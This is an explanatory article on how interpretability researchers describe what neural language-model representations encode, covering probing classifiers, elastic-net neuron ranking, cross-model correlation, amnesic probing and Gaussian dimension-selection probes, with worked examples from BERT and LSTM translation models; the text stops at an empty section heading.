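# How probes, example inputs and human labels describe what neural representations encode

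## What it means to describe a representation

A neural network that processes text turns each word into a long list of numbers and does all its further computation on those numbers. Nobody decides what each number stands for. Training adjusts the network until it does well at some task, such as guessing a missing word, and what the numbers come to track is a by-product. Interpretability researchers, who study how such systems work inside, have developed several ways to describe what these lists encode in terms a person can read. One approach is to train a small classifier to find the numbers that track a known property, such as past tense. Another is to collect the words that raise a given number, or the words to which the network gives similar lists, and have a person or a second language model name what those words share.

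In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) recall that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network in 1986 that learned the English past tense, and that they could exhaustively describe a small version with 8 input and 8 output units. Nobody can do that for a language model with a hundred million weights or more, so any description of such a model is partial, and what we learn from it depends heavily on which part the method picks out.

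### One word, 768 numbers

Many studies in this area examine BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its base version passes a sentence such as "She walked home" through 12 layers, and at each layer "walked" has a vector of 768 numbers. That vector is the word's **representation** at that layer. Each of the 768 positions is a **neuron**, also called a dimension, and its value for this occurrence of "walked" is its **activation**. Neuron 312 is the same position in every word's vector, but its activation might be −0.4 for "walked" and 1.3 for "home".

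Papers define "neuron" differently, which can confuse readers who move between them. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word for a single dimension in the output of any component, so a layer of BERT-base outputs 768 neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reserves it for the intermediate dimensions inside a layer's feed-forward part, which is typically four times as wide as the representation. The first, broader sense fits probing, where researchers usually read a layer's output.

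A representation belongs to one occurrence of a word in a sentence. In "The bull charged the man" and "The prosecutor charged the man", a pair of examples from *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020), BERT's vectors for "charged" differ because BERT mixes in information from the surrounding words. *Picking BERT's Brain* found that BERT's vectors for verbs encode the verb's subject more than they encode unrelated nouns. BERT also splits rarer words into pieces, so a past-tense verb can end in a separate piece, "##ed", with its own vector. According to *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021), these endings have a consistently high influence, at every layer, on predictions of whether a sentence is in the past or the present. Researchers who want one vector per word usually average the vectors of the word's pieces.

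A table can show how a network represents a collection of text, with a row for each word and a column for each neuron. The row for "walked" is its representation, and each column lists one neuron's activations across the collection. A researcher can read down a column and look for what the words with high values have in common, or compare rows and look for words with similar representations.

### Properties, probes and their training data

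A **property** is a label that someone defined before looking inside the network. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, write each property as an attribute and a value. For example, the verb "has" is labelled person = 3, number = singular, tense = present, and "walked", in the running example, is labelled tense = past. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, also used properties that aren't grammatical, such as categories of meaning like months of the year, and a word's position in the sentence.

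A **probe** is a separate classifier that predicts a property from a representation. In the notation of Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the network is a function *f*, its representation of an input *x* at layer *l* is *f*ₗ(*x*), and the probe is a second function *g* that maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a predicted property *z*. Researchers train *g* on labelled examples and leave *f* as it was. For tense, the training data would look like this, with invented numbers:

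| Word in its sentence | Representation (768 numbers) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She **walked** home | 0.21, −1.07, 0.88, … | past |
| She **walks** home | 0.19, 0.64, 0.91, … | present |
| They **sang** badly | −0.55, −0.92, 0.13, … | past |
| They **sing** badly | −0.51, 0.70, 0.10, … | present |

The left-hand column is for the human reader, and the probe receives only the vectors and the labels. In this toy table, the second number is negative for every past-tense verb and positive for every present-tense one, so a probe could rely on that neuron alone. It would classify "sang" correctly even though it isn't spelled like "walked". Researchers then run the trained probe on words they kept out of training. If it does well, the representation contains information about tense. Belinkov describes training a probe as estimating the mutual information between vector and label, which is how much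 knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label.

A probe's high accuracy on the whole vector doesn't show which dimensions encode the information. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call the search for these dimensions *intrinsic probing*. In their data, two of BERT's 768 dimensions largely separate English past tense from present, and two are few enough for a person to plot and inspect.

### Features that are not single neurons

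Real neurons are harder to describe than the ones in the toy table. Feldhus and Kopf explain that one neuron often responds to diverse and apparently unrelated inputs. The usual explanation is that a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a combination of several neurons. If so, a list of what a single neuron does would mix fragments of many concepts.

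A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network, which researchers train to take a representation *h* and rebuild it from a longer list of units while keeping most of those units at zero:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant vector, *m* is larger than 768, and only a few of the activations *a* are nonzero for any one input. Each *d* is a direction in the space of representations, called a **sparse autoencoder feature**. Ideally, the vector for "walked" splits into a direction for past tense, one for movement on foot and a few others. Training uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each direction means. It is also unsettled whether features are the better unit, since Feldhus and Kopf cite results from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did worse than plain linear probes.

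### Labels, exemplars and free text

Suppose a researcher wants to state what certain neurons have to do with "walked". One way is to attach a **label from a fixed list** to neurons, as in "past tense: neurons 41 and 310". The researcher starts with a property and looks for the neurons associated with it. Two papers set the pattern for this kind of probing. Dalvi and colleagues use the weights of a linear probe to rank neurons, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use a probe built on Gaussian distributions to select a small set of dimensions. Neither method produces sentences about neurons. Dalvi and colleagues do print the top ten words for three neurons and remark, for instance, that one of the three is learning negation, but these remarks are their own interpretation of the words and activations.

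Another form of description starts from a neuron and lists its **exemplars**, the inputs on which it is most active. A hypothetical list might be "walked, strolled, marched, limped". The list is concrete, but readers have to interpret it themselves and may well get it wrong. All four words are in the past tense, describe ways of moving on foot and end in "-ed", and the list doesn't show which of these properties drives the neuron.

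Free text can describe a representation specifically, as in "past-tense verbs for moving on foot". In the method that Feldhus and Kopf survey, a language model receives the text fragments that most strongly activate a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature and writes a description, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". The description can name something that isn't on any list of properties, whereas a probe can find tense only if someone put tense on the list. However, Feldhus and Kopf report that these descriptions are often too broad, and that changing the prompt or the describing model can produce a different description of the same neuron.

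### The word as a linguist sorts it and as the model does

The statement "*walked* is a past-tense verb" describes the sentence and is true whether or not any network processes it. A probe only tests whether one can recover that fact from the vector. "At this layer, the vector for *walked* lies close to those for *strolled* and *trudged*" is a fact about the network, and it could be false at another layer or in another model. To find facts of this second kind, researchers measure the distances between vectors, group the close ones, and only then look for what the members of a group share. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, describe such clustering as the unsupervised counterpart of probing, which explores the same representations without labels chosen beforehand.

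The groups need not match a linguist's categories. BERT is trained to predict missing words, and grammar, topic, spelling and position in the sentence can all help with that. A distance computed over 768 numbers combines these influences, whereas a grammatical category isolates one of them. The vectors near "walked" might therefore belong to past-tense verbs for moving on foot, which are not a standard grammatical category.

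*Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations* (2022) derived a set of states from a model's representations and found that their meanings do not necessarily align with well-defined linguistic annotations, even though the researchers had picked the best-aligned version from many training runs. The study also found familiar categories, such as tense, which the suffix "#ed" encodes. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses "latent concepts" to mean groups of representations to which a person can give a meaning. It found that BERT separates decimals used as percentages from decimals used as sums of money, although part-of-speech tagging treats both as numbers.

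The phrase "as the model has sorted it" slightly overstates BERT's role. BERT outputs only vectors. The researcher chooses the distance measure and the number of groups used to cluster them, and different choices would move some of the boundaries.

### Encoded information and used information

A representation **encodes** information if a classifier can predict that information from it, as when a probe reads past tense from the vector for "walked" almost without error. The model **uses** the information only if altering it changes the model's output. Belinkov and Glass describe a machine translation system whose sentence vectors let a classifier predict tense about 90% of the time, although the system's translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. The gap suggests, at best, that the system encoded tense information it didn't use, since the two figures come from different tasks.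 A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the output changes.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted properties from BERT's final representations and measured how well it could still predict words. For each property, they repeatedly trained linear classifiers and deleted the directions those classifiers relied on, until no linear classifier could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Before deletion, a probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for constant guessing, so BERT encodes phrase beginnings. Deleting this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. A probe identified coarse part-of-speech categories (noun, verb and so on) 92% of the time, and deleting those cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it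 only to 90%.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so their result covers only the last step from representation to word. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared their deletion method with two newer ones and found both more precise. In two of three cases, deleting random directions did more damage than the older method's targeted deletion, so the exact size of such drops is somewhat doubtful. The phrase-boundary case still shows that a good probe score alone is not evidence that the model relies on what the probe found.

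### Where people come in

Sajjad and colleagues compare methods by whether they need a "human in the loop", and they mark probing as needing none. This is true while the probe runs, but people chose the properties, devised the tags and annotated the text from which the labels ultimately derive. Those decisions limit what a probe can find. If nobody labeled verbs for moving on foot, for example, probing will not identify a neuron for them.

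With exemplars, a person reads the examples at the end of the process. Sajjad and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which researchers took the 20 five-word contexts that most activated each neuron and worked out the concept by hand. BERT-base has 9,216 neurons, counting only the outputs of its 12 layers, so this method would require reading about 184,000 snippets. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model for which GPT-4 has written neuron descriptions, has 307,200 neurons in the narrower sense and would require reading more than six million.

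Naming a group of neighbouring words requires similar judgement, and a person may be unable to do it. Dalvi and colleagues class a group as uninterpretable when a human cannot identify any relation among its words, but they allow that BERT may have learned a relation that people cannot grasp.

When a language model writes the descriptions, people can train it with sample descriptions or judge and correct its output. Feldhus and Kopf list studies in which people rated descriptions for correctness or readability, and others in which they judged whether a neuron or feature responds to one concept or several. A rater who sees only a description and a few top inputs can tell if the description fits those inputs badly, but needs to see other inputs to tell if a description that fits the top ones fails elsewhere.

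## Ranking neurons by the weights of a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds up the results. In the toy table of "walked" and "walks", training would give a large weight to the one neuron that separates the tenses and small weights to the others. A researcher can then see from the weights which neurons matter. Dalvi and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure they called Linguistic Correlation Analysis. They posted the paper in December 2018 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2019, so later work cites it under both years.

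### From weights to a ranking

As their probe, Dalvi and colleagues train a logistic regression classifier on the recorded activations and their labels. The classifier holds one weight per neuron for each label *l*, written θₗ, and converts the weighted sums into probabilities:

*P*(*l* | *x*) = exp(θₗ · *z*) / Σₖ exp(θₖ · *z*)

Here *z* is the representation of word *x*, and the sum in the denominator runs over all labels *k*. Training looks for the weights that minimise

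*L*(θ) = −Σᵢ log *P*(*l*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probability. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights (the L1 penalty), and the third adds up their squares (the L2 penalty). The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

The L1 penalty rises by the same amount for every unit of weight, so a weight that barely improves the predictions drops to exactly zero. The L2 penalty rises with the square of the weight, so it shrinks large weights but leaves few at exactly zero. The difference matters most when several neurons carry overlapping information. L1 alone (lasso) tends to give weight to one of these neurons and none to the rest, while L2 alone (ridge) spreads the weight over the group. Sajjad and colleagues describe one neuron study that used only L1 and another that used only L2. Dalvi and colleagues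 used both penalties (the **elastic net**) because they expected some properties to be encoded by single neurons and others by groups.

For a single label, neurons are ranked by absolute weight. The sign doesn't matter, since a neuron whose activation drops for past-tense verbs is as useful as one whose activation rises. To produce one ranking for a tag set with dozens of labels, Dalvi and colleagues use each label's *weight mass*, the sum of its absolute weights. Their algorithm starts with a small percentage *p*. For each label, it takes the top neurons that together account for *p*% of the weight mass and adds them to the ranking. It then raises *p* step by step to 100, appending any new neurons each time.

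Suppose a probe has four neurons and these invented weights for two of its labels:

| Neuron | Weight, past-tense verb | Share of mass | Weight, noun | Share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.5% | 1.0 | 50% |
| B | −2.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 10% |
| C | 0.9 | 22.5% | −0.3 | 15% |
| D | 0.6 | 15% | −0.5 | 25% |

For each label, the algorithm selects the fewest neurons whose weights make up at least *p*% of that label's total. At *p* = 1, it selects B for past-tense verbs and A for nouns. D joins once *p* passes 50, because A alone no longer covers the noun quota, and C joins once *p* passes 60. The ranking is therefore A and B (tied), then D, then C, although C's largest weight (0.9) exceeds D's (0.6). Because the algorithm compares shares, a label with large weights overall can't fill the top of the list by itself.

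The merging step matters a good deal. In *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, the journal version of this work, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) kept 20% of BERT's neurons and set the rest to zero. The probe tagged 90.2% of words with the right part of speech when they chose the neurons by the merged ranking, and 67.9% when they chose them by the size of the weights alone.

### When two neurons carry the same information

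A weight measures what a neuron contributes alongside all the others, which can differ from how informative the neuron is by itself. Suppose a probe gives neuron E a weight of 2.0 and a less informative neuron G a weight of 1.2. If we add a neuron F whose activations are identical to E's on every input, E and F affect the probe's predictions only through the sum of their weights, so weights of 2.0 and 0 give the same predictions as 1.0 and 1.0. The L1 penalty is 2.0 either way, but the L2 penalty is 4.0 if E has all the weight and 2.0 if the two share it equally, so training with the elastic net settles close to 1.0 each. (The total rises slightly above 2.0 because sharing the weight reduces the L2 penalty, but the change is small when the penalties are small.) G now ranks first at 1.2, so someone who kept only the top neuron would keep a worse predictor than E.

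With lasso alone, every split between E and F costs the same, and which of them ranks higher depends on accidents of training.

Exact duplicates are an extreme case, but strongly correlated neurons are common. Sajjad and colleagues cite a 2020 study that classed 85% of the neurons in pretrained models as redundant. One remedy is to group correlated neurons and keep one from each group before training the probe. In the example, this would remove F and put E back on top. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) provides a function for this. Scale can also distort a ranking, since a neuron whose activations are ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers and suggest first rescaling all neurons to a common mean and spread.

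*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared the elastic-net ranking with five others on three models, including BERT. The elastic net's top neurons overlapped by up to 66% with those of Probeless, a method that trains no classifier and scores each neuron by the difference between its average activation on words with the property and on other words. Probeless scores neurons one at a time, so correlated neurons can't split weight between them as they can in a probe. The overlap therefore suggests that this splitting usually leaves many of the top neurons in place. However, the match between the elastic net's choices on BERT and a ranking pooled from all the methods fell from 0.54 at layer 6 to 0.39 at layer 12, the last layer. Fan and colleagues attributed the difficulty of the last layer to its highly correlated neurons.

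### What the first probes had to beat

Dalvi and colleagues applied the method to translation systems and a language model, all built from LSTMs, a design that reads a sentence word by word and was standard before BERT. The translation systems worked between English and French or from German to English. The language model was trained on the source side of the same texts. In the translation systems, they studied only the encoder, which reads the source sentence. It has 2,000 neurons in two layers, each reading in both directions with 500 neurons per direction.

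The probes predicted part-of-speech tags, finer morphological tags (French and German only) and semantic tags (English only). Most tasks used 20,000 training sentences. Automatic taggers supplied the part-of-speech and morphological labels, so a probe with perfect accuracy would have reproduced a tagger's output, including its mistakes.

The researchers chose the penalties by hand after a grid search on English part-of-speech tags. The probe scored 94.0% without any penalty and 93.4% with the value they chose, 0.00001 for both λ₁ and λ₂. Raising λ₁ to 0.01 cut accuracy to about 48%. At 0.1, accuracy was 14.3%, presumably because every weight had fallen to zero and the probe gave all words the same tag.

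A high score means little if one can get it without the network. Dalvi and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, and gives words it has never seen the most frequent tag overall:

| Task | Baseline | Translation model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French part of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 90.1 |
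| English part of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 86.0 |
| German part of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 86.5 |

The margins are thin, exceeding four points in only two of the twelve cases. Dalvi and colleagues write that the probes beat the baseline everywhere except on French part of speech in the language model, but in their results the probe for French morphology in the translation model also falls short, at 88.0% against a baseline of 89.5%.

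The baseline predicts tags from word identity alone. A probe that only recognised words from their vectors and assigned them their usual tags could therefore get most of the way to these scores. The weights would still be informative, because the vectors do encode word identity. But a neuron near the top of the ranking for nouns might respond to particular common nouns rather than to nouns in general. The best evidence that a probe uses more than word identity comes from the English semantic tags, where the score for the translation model is nearly six points above the baseline.

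### Masking neurons and retraining the probe

To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the neurons at the top or the bottom of it, in two different ways. In the first, they left the trained probe as it was and set all other activations to zero in the test data. In the second, they trained a new probe on the selected neurons alone. These are the accuracies for English part-of-speech tags in the translation model, where the probe with all neurons scored 93.5%:

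| Neurons kept | Top, masked | Bottom, masked | Top, retrained | Bottom, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| 15% | 78.3 | 17.9 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

The masking test confirms that the ranking reflects which neurons this particular probe depends on, but it doesn't show whether the other neurons are uninformative. The probe scored 69.8% with only the top tenth of neurons and 15.8% with only the bottom tenth. The bottom neurons rank low because the probe gave them small weights, so on their own they contribute little to its output, whatever information they carry. The 15.8% is close to the 14.3% that the heavily penalised probe scored in the grid search.

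Retraining can show whether the bottom neurons also encode part of speech, because the new probe's weights are fitted to those neurons alone. With the bottom 200 neurons, a retrained probe reaches 80.6%. These neurons must therefore also contain information about part of speech, which the first probe used little because the top neurons already supplied it. The remaining gap between 89.1% and 80.6% shows that the information is spread unevenly.

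Both figures are below the word-frequency baseline of 91.6%, and even the top 20% of neurons reach only 91.2%. The selected neurons preserve most of the full probe's accuracy but lose all of its advantage over the baseline.

The results are weaker still for fine-grained morphological tags, where the top 10% of neurons by weight did only slightly better than the bottom 10%. Without retraining, the German probe for the translation model scored 21.8% with the top 10% and 15.7% with the bottom 10%. After retraining, the scores were 79.3% and 75.4%.

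Retraining has its own weakness, because a new classifier can do well with almost any neurons. Fan and colleagues showed this on BERT by training classifiers to tell words with a given part-of-speech tag from an equal number of other words. With 100 neurons picked at random from a layer's 768, the classifiers averaged 92%, compared with 98% for the best ranking they tested this way. Following a 2021 critique by Antverg and Belinkov, they add that such a test favours rankings that come from classifiers.

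### Neurons that several models share

For cases without labels, where a probe is no help, Dalvi and colleagues proposed a second method, Cross-model Correlation Analysis. Its premise is that if some piece of information is important for translation, separately trained translation models will each devote a neuron to it. The researchers split their data for each language pair into three parts and trained a model on each, with the same settings but different random starting weights. They then scored neuron *j* of model *i* by its best match in any other model:

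score(*i*, *j*) = max ρ(*M*ᵢⱼ, *M*ᵢ′ⱼ′), over all models *i*′ ≠ *i* and all their neurons *j*′

*M*ᵢⱼ is the list of neuron *j*'s activations over an evaluation text, and ρ is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together and 0 when they have no linear relation. If neuron 7 of the first model and neuron 212 of the second both become more active towards the end of each sentence, and their correlation is 0.95, then neuron 7 scores at least 0.95. The two neurons can be at different positions in their networks. The formula as printed uses the signed correlation, so a perfect negative correlation with another neuron would not raise a neuron's score.

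The researchers also removed neurons from the translation model itself and measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by about half a point. In the language models, too, removing the top neurons first did far more damage than removing the bottom ones first.

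The neurons that rank highest by agreement across models are mostly not the ones whose values vary most, so high variance does not seem to explain why zeroing them disturbs the network more. Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons within a single model by variance and by distance from the mean. The top 50 neurons in these rankings overlapped with the cross-model top 50 by less than 10%, and removing neurons in those orders did less harm. Agreement across models seems to pick out something that these single-model statistics do not capture.

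In the same experiment, removing neurons from the top of the probe's part-of-speech or semantic ranking hurt translation less than removing them from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than removing them from the bottom of the cross-model ranking. Translation was slightly more sensitive to the semantic ranking than to the part-of-speech one. So the neurons a probe uses to predict grammar contribute somewhat to translation, or at least overlap with neurons that do, but translation depends more on other neurons.

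Many of the top cross-model neurons track a word's position in the sentence. Others correspond to conjunctions, determiners and punctuation. Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues (2018) report in *NeuroX*, the paper that accompanied the first version of the software, that neurons for sentence length and for the end of the sentence were the most salient across translation models. This makes sense because a translation model has to track how much it has translated and when to stop. The two methods agree in one case. When the researchers trained a probe to predict whether a word comes at the beginning, middle or end of its sentence, the probe's top neurons were the same position neurons that the cross-model method had found without labels.

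The cross-model ranking does not show what each neuron encodes. Someone still has to look at a neuron's activations, or use a probe, to learn that it tracks position.

### Closed-class and open-class words

Linguists call a class of words closed if a language rarely adds to it. Articles, conjunctions and the names of the months are closed classes. Nouns, verbs and adjectives are open classes, and Sajjad and colleagues cite "chillax" as a recent addition. Dalvi and colleagues counted how many of the translation models' neurons were needed, for each label, to make up 25% of the weight mass. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, and place names also needed many. Full stops, question words such as "where" and German postpositions needed fewer than ten, and months of the year needed just a couple.

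In the 2023 journal paper, Durrani and colleagues found the same contrast in transformers, with as few as ten neurons for determiners and numbers. They explain it by the variety of contexts in which open-class words occur. A simpler explanation for part of the contrast may be that some labels cover only a few words. There are twelve months, so a neuron that responds to twelve words can identify that label completely, whereas no short list of words covers the nouns. The counts also depend on the penalties, since a stronger L2 penalty spreads weight over more neurons, and on redundancy, since ten near-copies of one neuron would count as ten. They are better for comparing labels within one probe than for estimating how many neurons in a network encode nouns.

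Some neurons ranked high for several labels. Dalvi and colleagues found neurons common to all forms of the adjective and others specific to comparatives or superlatives. In French, one neuron for the future tense in the part-of-speech ranking corresponded to several in the morphological ranking, which distinguishes "she will go" from "they will go". The researchers took this as a sign that the model represents a hierarchy of linguistic properties. This result is also expected from the tag sets, because the morphological tags subdivide the part-of-speech tags, so any neuron that helps to predict a broad category should also help to predict its subdivisions.

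After retraining, the top 10% of neurons beat the bottom 10% by an average of 12.8 points in the translation models and 25.5 points in the language models. The translation models might distribute information more evenly, but Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two kinds of model could arise solely because the translation models process sentences in both directions and the language models in only one.

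### The same method on pretrained transformers

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to four larger models: BERT, XLNet (a transformer of the same size that learns to predict words in varying orders), ELMo (an LSTM model) and a transformer version of ELMo. They joined the vectors from all layers into one, which for BERT has 9,984 numbers from the embedding layer and the 12 layers above it. When BERT split a word into pieces, they used the activations of the last piece.

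To the part-of-speech and semantic tags they added two syntactic tasks. Chunking marks where phrases begin and continue. CCG supertagging, named after a theory of grammar, gives each word one of 1,272 labels that describe how it combines with its neighbours. For BERT, the accuracies with a fifth of the neurons and no retraining, and the number of neurons needed to come within about half a point of the full probe after retraining, were as follows:

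| Task | All neurons | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0 | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 | 400 |
| Semantic tags | 92.1 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 400 |
| Chunking | 95.0 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 66.8 | 1,000 |
| CCG supertags | 92.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 59.1 | 1,500 |

For predicting part of speech, 4% of the neurons do nearly as well as all of them. The ranking helps less as the tasks become more syntactic, and for CCG supertags the top fifth of neurons is only four points better than a random fifth. Durrani and colleagues infer that information for complex tasks is more widely distributed. In the transformer version of ELMo, predicting CCG supertags required 2,365 neurons, a third of the network.

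The penalties complicate this inference. Dalvi and colleagues had set λ₁ and λ₂ by hand, and the 2020 study replaced this with an automatic search that maximises

*S*(λ₁, λ₂) = ½(*A*ₜ − *A*_b) − ½(*A*_z − *A*ₗ)

*A*ₜ is the accuracy with only the top 20% of neurons, *A*_b with only the bottom 20%, *A*ₗ with all neurons under the penalties being tested, and *A*_z without penalties. For BERT, the search chose λ₁ = 0.001 for part of speech and 0.00001 for CCG supertags. The CCG penalty is a hundred times weaker and pushes fewer weights to zero, so the CCG weights would look more spread out even if the underlying information were not. The search also favors penalties that widen the accuracy gap between the top and bottom fifths, so a wide gap between those two columns of the table is partly a result of how the penalties were chosen, and the comparison with random neurons is more informative.

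Durrani and colleagues also tested how much their probes memorise, using a *control task* devised by earlier researchers. The task gives each distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by learning the words one by one. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, selectivity was 14.5 points with all 9,984 neurons, which implies about 82% accuracy on the random tags. With the selected 400 neurons, selectivity rose to 31.7 points, which implies about 64%. They take the rise as evidence that their selection works. But a probe with any 400 neurons as inputs has less capacity to memorise than one with all 9,984, and the study doesn't report the selectivity of a random 400.

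Training one probe on all layers together shows which layers contribute the top neurons. In most of the models, neurons for part of speech and word meaning came mainly from lower layers, and neurons for CCG supertags came mainly from the final ones. BERT's top neurons were spread over all its layers, although its CCG neurons still tended to come from the final layers. Durrani and colleagues argue that this method gives a clearer answer than the usual separate probe for each layer. In the transformer version of ELMo, for example, separate probes for part of speech had scored almost equally at layers 1, 2 and 3, while the joint ranking pointed clearly to layer 1. This difference may be partly an artifact of the L1 penalty. If three layers carry nearly the same information, the penalty encourages the probe to take it from one of them, so a tiny advantage for layer 1 can become a large share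 of the top neurons.

Part-of-speech tagging required about the same number of neurons in BERT and XLNet overall, but each individual tag required far fewer in XLNet. XLNet's top neurons tended to be specific to one tag, while BERT's were shared across several. This would make the neurons for one property easier to isolate in XLNet than in BERT.

In 2023 Durrani and colleagues extended the analysis to RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, and to multilingual models. They found that neurons that predict a word's suffix were concentrated in the first two layers, and suggested that the network reassembles words split into pieces there. When they trained the models further on tasks such as judging sentiment, the linguistic neurons shifted to lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet but remained in the higher layers in BERT. They also concluded that many different subsets of neurons carry the same information,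 so a minimal set of 400 neurons is one of many sufficient sets.

### The software

The research group distributes these methods in a toolkit called NeuroX. The 2018 version had a graphical interface in which a user could rank a translation model's neurons, see their activations coloured onto a text, and set chosen neurons to zero or another value to see how the translation changed. The 2023 version is a Python library that works with most current transformers and includes several competing ranking methods, among them the Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. It also lets a user label words without an annotated corpus, by supplying a word list, a text pattern or a short function, such as one that marks every word ending in "-ing". The labels are only as accurate as the rule, and this one would mark the noun "ceiling" along with the verb form "walking".

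Most recent interpretability tools start from sparse autoencoder features rather than single neurons. *ConceptTracer* (2026) presents an interactive tool for comparing single neurons with predefined concepts and describes this kind of analysis as still underexplored.

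## Finding small sets of dimensions with a Gaussian probe

Most probing studies test only whether a classifier can predict a property from the whole representation, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call *extrinsic probing*. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), for example, showed that probes could predict a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, throughout the layers of modern language models. Intrinsic probing also aims to find which dimensions carry that information.

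By this definition, Dalvi and colleagues' weight ranking is already an intrinsic method. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected it was fragile, because a neuron's weight also depends on its variance, the penalties and which other neurons it correlates with. They proposed judging sets of dimensions directly, by how well a probe predicts the property from those dimensions alone.

### The search for the best set

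Suppose we want the 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions that together best predict tense. Let *h* be a word's representation, *C* a set of dimensions, and *h*_C the shorter vector that keeps only the dimensions in *C*. The task, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call *dimension selection*, is to find the set of at most *k* dimensions that maximises

Σₙ log *p*(*v*ₙ | *h*ₙ,_C)

Here *v*ₙ is the correct value (past or present) for the *n*th word in a held-out sample, and *p* is the probability that the probe gives it. The sum is called the log-likelihood. A word adds −0.11 if the probe gives its correct tense a probability of 0.9, and −4.6 if the probability is 0.01, so confident mistakes sharply lower a set's log-likelihood.

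There are about 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 dimensions out of 768, so nobody can try them all, and for probes in general nobody knows an efficient method that is sure to find the best set. A greedy search is far cheaper. It finds the best single dimension, then the best one to add to it, and so on. But the first step requires 768 trained probes, one per candidate, and the second requires 767. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues put the total at 768 × 50 = 38,400 probes for one property in one language. (The exact sum is 37,175, since each step has one candidate fewer.)

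Training a single linear probe and setting the unused neurons to zero would avoid the retraining. However, the part-of-speech tests showed that a masked probe can badly understate what the remaining neurons contain. The search needs a probe that can be trained once and still give sensible predictions from any subset of neurons.

### One Gaussian for each value

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues met this need by modelling the representations themselves. For each value *v* of an attribute, they describe the vectors of all training words with that value by a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. It has a mean vector μᵥ, with one entry per dimension, and a covariance matrix Σᵥ, a 768 × 768 table that records how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. The density of the Gaussian at a vector *h* is

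*N*(*h* | μᵥ, Σᵥ) = |2πΣᵥ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (*h* − μᵥ)ᵀ Σᵥ⁻¹ (*h* − μᵥ))

This says how common a vector like *h* is among past-tense verbs, for example. Bayes' rule turns it into a prediction:

*p*(*v* | *h*) = *p*(*v*) *N*(*h* | μᵥ, Σᵥ) / Σᵤ *p*(*u*) *N*(*h* | μᵤ, Σᵤ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all values *u* of the attribute, and *p*(*v*) is how often value *v* occurs. If a vector is three times as common among past-tense verbs as among present-tense ones, and the two tenses are equally frequent, the probe gives "past" a probability of 0.75. Statisticians call this classifier quadratic discriminant analysis. Its boundary between two values can be a curve, such as an ellipse or a parabola, whereas a linear probe's boundary is always straight.

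A Gaussian probe is easy to restrict to a subset of neurons because any selection of coordinates from a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian. The mean of neuron 41 and its covariance with neuron 310 are the same whether or not the probe includes the other 766 neurons. To get the probe for the set {41, 310}, one keeps only entries 41 and 310 of each mean vector and rows and columns 41 and 310 of each covariance matrix, then applies Bayes' rule. This requires no retraining, so 37,175 quick evaluations replace the 37,175 training runs. The experiments on all languages together took less than three days on one graphics processor.

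### The prior

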